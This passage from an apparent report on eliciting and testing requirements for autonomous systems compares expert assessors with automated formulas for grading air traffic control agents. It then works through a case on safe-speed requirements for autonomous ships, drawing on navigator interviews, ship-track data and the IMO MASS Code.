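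More instructors can't make up for too few exercises, though. An agent that makes a serious error in one exercise out of five has a 51% chance of getting through three without one. *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence*, a study of an exam for trainee surgeons, reports a reliability of 0.77 between examiners, but only 0.70 for the whole exam of eight tasks. The exam would need 14 tasks to exceed 0.80, and by the formula above, three would reach only about 0.47. Half an hour of air traffic contains more decisions than many surgical tasks, so the agents' exam may be more reliable than that, but three exercises still look too few.

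Agreement can also change from one exam to the next. In *Evaluation of the objective structured clinical examination*, a study of trainees in nuclear medicine, the exam's internal consistency ranged from 0.05 to 0.76 over six years. Asking assessors for reasons doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *Should we pursue inter-rater reliability or diversity?*, Weber, Roth and colleagues (2013) had three pairs of airline captains assess two pilots on video, and found that they could give similar reasons for different grades. The same difficulty arises when interviewed experts agree on a principle but not on a case.

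On their own, the results wouldn't justify certifying an agent that passed, even though NATS already uses this exam for people. Trainees who pass go on to more advanced training before they control real traffic alone. An examiner can also assume that a person who handles one crossing conflict well will handle a slightly different one, but software may not. The results are still good enough to guide developers and to show that an agent isn't ready.

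### Judging autonomous ships

For *MASS, COLREG, and technologies* (2024), researchers also used expert assessors, adapting ship's bridge simulators to test collision-avoidance software for autonomous ships and having lecturers who teach in such simulators judge its performance. The "ordinary practice of seamen" was very hard to turn into an algorithm, partly because seafarers avoid collisions in many ways. The researchers found it useful for experienced seafarers and programmers to test and revise the software together, a purpose the instructors' reports served for Hawk.

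In *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems* (2025), Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues at DNV, the ship certification company, discuss what human testers should do when a program runs and grades most of the tests. In their account, testers set up the process, examine the overall results, check individual cases and run some tests by hand, which they choose from past accidents, known weaknesses and situations at the edge of what the system can handle.

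Vasanthan and colleagues argue that a tester who works closely with a system learns its behaviour and limits, and so can judge how far to trust it. This is plausible, but they offer no experiment showing that such testers find more faults. Familiarity could also make a tester more forgiving. It can make a tester harsher too, as with one controller in Procter and colleagues' study who described a growing "negativity" towards an agent that kept repeating a mistake. Using different assessors for different exercises would stop one bad impression from affecting every grade.

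The paper notes that current rules don't explicitly require new tests after a software update, even though updates can change a system's behaviour in ways that are hard to predict. This is a particular problem when experts do the grading, because they can't regrade a ship every time its developers fix a bug, whereas a program can rerun 10,000 tests overnight.

### Choosing between an assessor and a formula

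The best argument for assessors is that they can respond to something nobody anticipated. The instructors noticed that Hawk did not try to have an aircraft circle while it lost height, although no one had written a requirement for this manoeuvre. Assessors can also take context into account, and treat the same distance between two aircraft as careful in one situation and careless in another. In *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026) reject purely automatic testing because it "cannot capture the situational judgements made by trained controllers".

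Formulas take much less time to apply than expert assessment. The Bluebird simulator can run a single sector about 50 times faster than real time, so a 30-minute exercise takes 36 seconds and 3,000 exercises take 30 hours. An assessor would need 1,500 hours to watch them at normal speed. Even the agreement test, with 19 runs and seven instructors for each, took at least 66 hours of viewing if the runs lasted half an hour. A formula also gives the same verdict every time, and an outsider can read it and dispute its numbers. An assessor's report gives reasons, but another assessor might have given a different grade.

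The two also differ in how they treat unfamiliar behaviour. Falcon lost marks partly because its solutions didn't look like the ones the course teaches. If its paths were just as safe and used less fuel, the assessors may have been penalising a good idea. But Kent and colleagues point out that such paths can look erratic to controllers and be difficult to express in standard radio phrases. An agent that works alongside people has to be predictable to do its job well. To judge whether a lower mark is justified, the analyst can ask the assessor what harm the unusual path could do. An answer such as "the next controller wouldn't know what it was doing" is a reason to mark it down. If the assessor says only "we don't do it that way", the analyst needs to ask a further question.

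A formula is suitable where experts' verdicts depend on things a program can measure, and where a rare failure would be serious enough to need thousands of tests. An expert assessor is more useful where experts reliably recognise bad work but keep finding new reasons for calling it bad. If the assessors disagree with one another, having them grade the system only hides that disagreement.

### Combining the two

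Most projects can use both automated measures and expert judgement. Pepper and colleagues describe a scheme in which software records losses of separation, fuel use, missed exit conditions and the number of instructions, along with indicators of whether safety is assured. Controllers then watch the agent, question its plans and take over aircraft if they want to. The team notes that no detailed published standards exist for machine learning in this field, so a regulator would have no established rule for how much weight to give each kind of evidence.

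With 3,000 simulated exercises, a program could pick out every failure, and instructors could watch those along with the 20 narrowest passes and 20 random ones. The narrow passes test the numbers in the formulas, and the random ones can reveal faults that no formula covers. If such a fault occurs in a tenth of the passes, 20 random ones have an 88% chance of including it, but if it occurs in a hundredth, the chance is only 18%. Assessors are therefore likely to miss rare faults that nobody thought to formalise, though they will usually find common ones.

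Kent and colleagues propose making assessment part of the elicitation. Controllers would watch Mallard's solutions and either accept each one or give the alternative they prefer, and the researchers would record when and why they disagreed. These records could show whether controllers share a norm or follow the habits of their own sectors. The team has not yet done this systematically.

Assessment can also continue after the exam. Karp and Iannotta, in the magazine *Aerospace America*, describe a plan for an agent to receive live traffic data and instruct simulated copies of the aircraft, so that researchers can compare its decisions with those of the controllers on duty. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes a hypothetical later stage, in which an agent that has passed the exam recommends instructions and a controller decides whether to give them. Software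 would monitor safety and efficiency throughout, and assessors would review the agent periodically. No agent has reached this stage, and according to the paper there is no established route to certification for an agent that learns by trial and error.

Any scheme that uses both formulas and assessors needs a rule, agreed beforehand, for handling disagreements between them. Without one, developers under pressure to release the system will be tempted to rely on the more favourable verdict. If a formula rejects a run that an assessor accepts, the analyst can trace the failure as she would any other, and may find that the requirement is wrong. If an assessor rejects a run for a safety reason but every formula accepts it, it is safer to hold back the system until other assessors have reviewed the run without knowing the first assessor's grade.

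## A worked case: safe speed for autonomous ships

Rule 6 of the collision regulations requires a speed at which a ship can avoid a collision and stop in time, but gives no number. Rule 19 repeats the duty for fog and other restricted visibility. Porathe points out in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) and the COLREGS* (2019) that the rule doesn't define "restricted" either. Navigators fill these gaps from experience, which the regulations call "the ordinary practice of seamen", but the designers of an autonomous ship have to specify numbers.

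### What eight navigators said

For *Safe Vessel Operations* (2023), Dreyer interviewed eight men working in Norway: two fast-ferry captains and six maritime pilots, who guide ships through local waters. Seven had at least 21 years of experience. Dreyer, a former watch officer, conducted and analysed all the interviews alone and reports reaching saturation with the eighth.

The main questions were general, such as "How do you determine safe speed?" The navigators tended to start with the law, Rule 6 of the collision regulations, and say that a safe speed is one that lets you stop before you reach a danger. Then they corrected themselves, because they go through narrow waterways at full speed and feel safe doing so. One said that he doesn't usually think about the collision regulations at all when he sets a speed. An analyst who recorded only the first answers would have captured the rule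 and missed how navigators choose a speed in practice.

The navigators care most about control of the vessel and the situation. Going slower gives them more time and more room to manoeuvre, but wind and current push a slow ship further off its course, and below a certain speed most ships stop responding to the rudder. The navigators considered the 5-knot limit in some Norwegian ports unsafe for many vessels. Fast ferries steer much better at 10 to 12 knots, and some old cruise ships hardly turn at all below 10 knots.

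Full speed is therefore the default, and the navigators slow down when necessary to stay in control. They also slow down to protect small or moored boats from the ship's wash. Sometimes they slow down in open water, well before a narrow passage, to let other ships come out first. In a log, this would look like slowing down for no reason.

Timetables also keep speeds up. Some of the navigators said that slowing down can involve bureaucracy and repercussions, and that they sometimes felt pressured to go at speeds they considered unsafe. Their examples all involved passenger vessels. "Full speed unless there's a reason to slow down" therefore partly reflects commercial pressure, and an analyst shouldn't record it as a norm of good seamanship.

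The navigators roughly agreed about visibility. They called more than 1 nautical mile good, became more alert between 1 mile and half a mile, and would consider slowing down below half a mile. But they would keep their normal speed through fog in open water with no traffic, relying on radar. Visibility of 900 metres seemed fine for a 100-metre ship but less so for a 300-metre one. When Dreyer asked them to rank the factors, some chose one as the most important and then changed their minds, because the order depends on the situation.

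Several of these answers are close to predicates already:

| What the navigators said | Possible predicate |
|---|---|
| Water is open if the ship can safely make a U-turn in it | The ship's turning circle fits inside the clear water around it |
| Traffic is dense when you can't keep clear of everyone at your usual speed | No course at normal speed keeps the required distance from every vessel |
| Wet snow makes radar unreliable | The share of false echoes is above a set limit |
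| Slowing down too much in a strong side wind costs control | Speed is below the minimum for steering in the present wind |

"Dense traffic" is the most useful of these because it shows why a count of nearby ships wouldn't work. The same ten vessels can be dense traffic for a tanker that maneuvers poorly but light traffic for a more maneuverable ferry.

Most of the quotations Dreyer prints are composites, written to express what the interviewees had in common. A reader can't tell from them how many of the eight would set a ferry's minimum speed at 10 knots, or whether the two ferry captains are among those who would. An analyst would need the transcripts to link a requirement to one navigator's words.

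### What the ships' tracks show

In *Safe Speed for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2021), published two years before the interviews, Dreyer tried to get the answer from ships' behaviour. Larger ships continually broadcast their position and speed by radio. Dreyer combined almost seven years of these broadcasts from a patch of open sea off western Norway with readings from a visibility sensor on a nearby platform. After Dreyer removed vessels such as fishing boats and dredgers, whose speed depends on their work, the data covered 14,420 passages by cargo ships.

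Legal commentators treat visibility as the main factor in safe speed, so ships should have slowed down as it got worse. They did so only in moderate conditions:

| Visibility | Passages | Average speed (knots) |
|---|---|---|
| 19–20 km | 9,019 | 11.53 |
| 9–10 km | 267 | 10.46 |
| 4–5 km | 199 | 9.75 |
| 1–2 km | 94 | 11.33 |
| Under 1 km | 174 | 11.75 |

A straight line fitted to the data explains 3.3% of the variation in speed. Speeds fall and then rise again, so a curve would fit better, but the averages for all 20 visibility bands imply that it would explain only about 5%.

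Average speed was highest in the thickest fog, but the difference from clear weather was 0.22 knots, which could easily be chance with only 174 passages. The data do rule out a large reduction in average speed. Dreyer compares them with a court case about a collision between two ships, the Hagen and the Boulgaria. The case suggests that a ship with radar, capable of 13.5 knots, should slow to about 8 or 9 knots when visibility is around 1.1 kilometres. The averages show no such reduction.

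There are at least two innocent explanations. Fog tends to form in light winds, so the ships in fog probably had calmer seas, which would let them go faster. The study area was also open sea, where the navigators in the later interviews saw little reason to slow down for fog alone. The records don't include how much traffic each ship met, so they can't show whether crews slowed down in fog when other ships were close.

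Dreyer concluded that a ship can't learn safe speeds simply by copying recorded ones. Either the legal reading of Rule 6 is wrong or the recorded speeds aren't always safe, and the tracks can't show which. The interviews help because they give the reasons for a speed. A ferry leaves the same track whether it stays at full speed because its captain has good control or because it is running late.

### Two draft requirements

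Suppose an analyst now drafts two requirements for one autonomous cargo ship. All the numbers in them are invented.

- **Stopping:** the ship must always be able to stop within half the visibility, slowing down at 0.05 metres per second squared.
- **Steering:** the ship must never drop below 10 knots, so that it can keep steering.

The stopping requirement comes from the navigators' first answers, and the steering requirement comes from what they said after thinking about their own work. The stopping requirement uses half the visibility because an oncoming ship may need the other half.

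A ship that starts at speed v and slows down at a steady rate a travels v²/(2a) before it stops. If V is the visibility, that distance must be no more than V/2, so v² can be at most a × V. With speed in metres per second and visibility in metres, the requirements are:

- □ (speed ≤ √(0.05 × visibility))
- □ (speed ≥ 5.14), which is 10 knots

Half a nautical mile is 926 metres, and the square root of 0.05 × 926 is 6.8 metres per second, or 13.2 knots. The same calculation for other distances gives:

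| Visibility (nautical miles) | Highest speed for stopping (knots) | Lowest speed for steering (knots) | Can the ship meet both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.7 | 10 | yes |
| 0.5 | 13.2 | 10 | yes |
| 0.25 | 9.4 | 10 | no |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 10 | no |

The two limits meet at a visibility of about 0.29 nautical miles. In thicker fog, no ship could satisfy both requirements, so the two aren't realisable together unless the analyst assumes that such fog never occurs.

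The steering requirement also has a simpler fault: a ship violates it by braking below 10 knots to avoid a yacht ahead, so a ship that complies can never use the stopping ability that the other requirement protects. It also conflicts with Rule 19, under which a ship that hears a fog signal ahead must generally slow to the minimum speed at which it can keep its course, and stop if necessary. The analyst can fix this by adding "unless the ship is slowing down to avoid a collision", and another exception for harbours, but neither covers a ship that is simply making its way through thick fog.

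The analyst can also test the stopping requirement against the court case. At 1.1 kilometres it allows 14.4 knots, so the ship could have kept to its full 13.5. To lower the limit to the 8 or 9 knots the case suggests, she would have to assume a deceleration of only 0.015 to 0.02 m/s². The stopping requirement would then start to conflict with the steering requirement at a visibility of 0.7 to 0.9 nautical miles, well inside the range where the navigators were merely more alert. Bringing the stopping requirement closer to the legal reading therefore makes it conflict more often with what the navigators said about control.

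### The question this sends back to the navigators

To resolve the clash, the analyst has to go back to the navigators, and she now has a much better question than "What is a safe speed?" She can ask about the last time visibility dropped to a quarter of a mile while they were in a narrow channel, and what they did. The answer might change the requirements in several ways:

| Possible answer | Change to the requirements |
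|---|---|
| "I wouldn't have gone in" | The ship waits in open water if visibility in the channel is below 0.29 miles |
| "I went down to 7 knots and she still steered" | The minimum speed is lower, at least for that ship in that wind |
| "I kept 10 knots and used the radar" | The stopping distance depends on how far the sensors can detect things, not on visibility |

The published interviews offer some support for waiting, since the navigators described slowing down early to avoid trouble in confined water. But Porathe notes that in many parts of the world ships regularly sail when the crew can't see their own bow from the bridge.

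Using radar would remove the conflict if the sensors reliably detected every hazard. With detection at 1 nautical mile, the speed limit would be 18.7 knots however thick the fog. But a radar that detects a tanker at that range may miss a kayak. The speed limit should probably be based on the distance at which the ship can detect the smallest craft it is likely to meet, and judging which craft are likely takes local knowledge. The navigators in Dreyer's study didn't expect small boats to be out on a dark night in a gale, and wouldn't slow down just in case. Where they knew small boats were likely, they would slow down beforehand or take another route. A requirement could include this knowledge as a table of the places, seasons and weather in which small boats are likely, and local pilots would have to fill it in.

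### Scoring a ship at 14 knots

Suppose the ship is doing 14 knots when visibility is half a nautical mile. Its margin is 13.2 − 14 = −0.8 knots for stopping and 14 − 10 = 4 knots for steering. The robustness value is the lower margin, −0.8, so the ship violates the requirement. It needs 519 metres to stop and has 463.

The verdict depends on the invented deceleration. The ship would just pass if it could slow down at 0.056 metres per second squared instead of 0.05. The verdict also depends on the choice of manoeuvre. The pilots preferred a U-turn to an emergency stop, and if this ship needed 450 metres of clear water ahead to turn round (another invented number), it could turn in time even though it couldn't stop. The analyst could write "able to stop or turn round" instead of "able to stop". That would match what the pilots do, but a court might not accept the new wording, because Rule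 6 requires the ship to be able to stop within an appropriate distance.

The navigators' verdict would depend on where the ship was. By their account, 14 knots would be unremarkable in empty open water, so the formula's alarm there would be false. In a busy channel they might well agree with the formula. A lawyer who took the Hagen case as a guide would probably object in both places and want the ship to go much slower than 13.2 knots. The analyst can add a predicate for open water to match the navigators' judgment, but a regulator then has to decide whether an autonomous ship may go through fog at full speed because people do.

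### How much weight eight interviews can bear

The interviews are good evidence that some experienced navigators consider too low a speed dangerous. The navigators gave several credible examples, and even a few are enough to show that "slower is always safer" is a bad requirement. The interviews also provide strong reasons not to use visibility alone as the trigger for slowing down.

The sample of eight can't show how common these views are. Dreyer describes it as both purposive and convenience, and if one navigator in ten would mention a norm, even a random sample of eight would have only a 57% chance of including someone who did. Anything specific to ferries comes from two captains at most. Pilots know their waters unusually well, which may be why they talked so much about familiarity with the area. Nobody in the sample was the master of a cargo ship arriving on an unfamiliar coast, which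 is the job many autonomous ships would do.

Dreyer accepts that navigators from other countries may read the rules differently, but argues that the findings may still apply widely because seafarers work in international crews under international rules. This is plausible for the idea of control but much less so for the half-mile threshold, since Norway has deep water, good navigation lights and relatively little traffic. The reported saturation doesn't show that the findings apply elsewhere, because it came from one analyst's reading of one fairly uniform group.

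The ship's deceleration and its minimum steering speed, however, are physical facts, and engineers could improve those invented numbers more by measuring them in sea trials, at different loads and in different winds, than by holding more interviews. Only the "half" in "half the visibility" is a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. If the ship could use the whole visibility to stop, the speed limit at half a mile of visibility would rise from 13.2 to 18.7 knots, and the clash with steering would begin only when visibility fell below 0.14 miles. The analyst should spend the navigators' time on that number and on the places where it ought to change.

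### Whether the regulations should contain numbers

If designers need numbers anyway, the regulations could specify them. Hannaford, Maes and Van Hassel (2022) summarise several such proposals in *Autonomous ships and the collision avoidance regulations*. One would require autonomous ships to keep a fixed distance from other vessels at a given speed and sea state. Another would give the software a definite speed for every combination of location, weather, traffic and ship handling.

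Verma, Varghese and colleagues, in *Resolving Legal Ambiguities for Safe MASS Navigation*, argue for more exact rules in software rather than in the treaty. They say that as long as the rules are qualitative and have no fixed order, an autonomous ship can't prove that it complied, and regulators can't trace responsibility after an accident. They use court judgments to arrange the rules in tiers, with emergencies at the top. They then write the rules in logic and have the program record which ones led to each manoeuvre. They also aim to put numbers on subjective clauses "where feasible". Much of that work remains to be done. For example, the visibility tier tests whether visibility is below a "limit", but the table of tiers doesn't give a value for it.

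Porathe opposes putting numbers in the regulations because the text would have to be very long, still wouldn't cover every situation, and would go out of date as ships and training changed. Local customs also differ. An officer on a ferry that crossed between Sweden and Denmark at over 30 knots told Porathe that the ferry kept out of the way of everything that moved, even when the rules required the other vessel to give way. Porathe would keep the regulations general and make the ships' algorithms precise, using recorded tracks and simulations to work out what "early" or "substantial" means in a particular area. Dreyer's tracking study gives reason to doubt this method, at least for speed. The method may work better for the timing of turns, where ships have to match what others expect.

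Most of the officers that Hannaford and colleagues surveyed were also against numbers. The researchers showed 223 licensed deck officers the existing wording of various rules alongside an amended version, and asked which would better preserve safety once autonomous ships were operating:

| Amendment | Preferred the existing rule | Preferred the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 6: preset speeds for autonomous ships, depending on location | 67.3% | 25.6% |
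| Rule 7: risk of collision means passing within 0.5 miles, in 6 minutes | 90.6% | 8.5% |
| Rule 8: a course change must be at least 15 degrees | 93.3% | 5.8% |

The rest considered the two versions equally good. Officers commented that half a mile means something very different for a sailing boat than for a fully loaded supertanker, and many called any fixed number dangerous.

The survey is much larger than Dreyer's study, though its participants were also recruited through professional networks and personal contacts. It tested only particular numbers, applied to every ship, so an officer who wanted a minimum turn of 30 degrees would have rejected 15 and been counted as opposing numerical rules. Preset speeds got more support than the other two amendments, perhaps because many ports already have speed limits. Those who objected to preset speeds said that location is only one of many factors,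 or that speed limits belong in local regulations.

These objections are much weaker against numbers for one ship in one place. Most of the navigators Dreyer interviewed doubted that anyone could draw a general flowchart for safe speed, but one was cautiously optimistic about a flowchart for a specific vessel in a specific location. The two draft requirements could be quite reasonable for one cargo ship on one route, though they would be absurd as a rule for all shipping.

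If each designer chooses the numbers, ships with different settings can confuse one another, as the Swedish simulator tests showed. Dreyer's doctoral thesis, *Safety of Autonomous Navigation* (2023), which brings together the tracking study and the interviews, recommends a goal-based approach to Rule 6. Designers would choose their own method of setting speed, but the ship would have to stay in control of the situation and act in ways that other vessels can understand. *Programming "The ordinary practice of seamen" into the AI-navigator* (2022) goes further and argues that automatic ships must mimic human navigation so that officers on other ships can understand their actions.

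A goal such as "in control" still needs a definition before anyone can test it. The interviews suggest that a ship is in control if, at every moment, it has at least one manoeuvre available that would keep it clear of every hazard it could meet. A program could check this in simulation. Someone would still have to decide which hazards to include, so goal-based rules move the elicitation from the people who write the regulations to the people who design and approve the ship. That seems better, provided the designers publish their numbers so that others can compare them.

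### The international code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, has taken a largely goal-based approach. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), its safety committee adopted a voluntary code for autonomous and remotely controlled cargo ships in May 2026, and the code took effect on 1 July. The master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even from ashore. IMarEST's *MASS Code*, an article from a professional body for marine engineers and scientists, reports that the code covers cargo ships of more than 500 gross tons on international voyages and sets outcomes, leaving operators free to choose how to achieve them.

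Rule 6 still applies under the code. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* reports, judging from a late draft, that the code incorporates the existing collision regulations by reference. A designer who follows the code therefore still has to work out what a safe speed is. The resolution at the front of IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* urges governments to help such ships operate if satisfied that the ships comply, so national authorities will have to judge whether a designer's answer is good enough.

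Before IMO writes a binding version of its voluntary code, it plans an experience-building phase in which governments and industry report how the code works in practice. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that the working group ran out of time to discuss how this phase should run, and the committee left the matter to its session in December 2026. Japan and an industry group had already proposed standard forms for the feedback. Governments and industry could use such a form to report the speed limits programmed into each ship and every occasion when the ship couldn't keep to them. Regulators would then have evidence about safe speed from many more waters than the Norwegian coast.

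The committee aims to adopt the binding code by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 instead.
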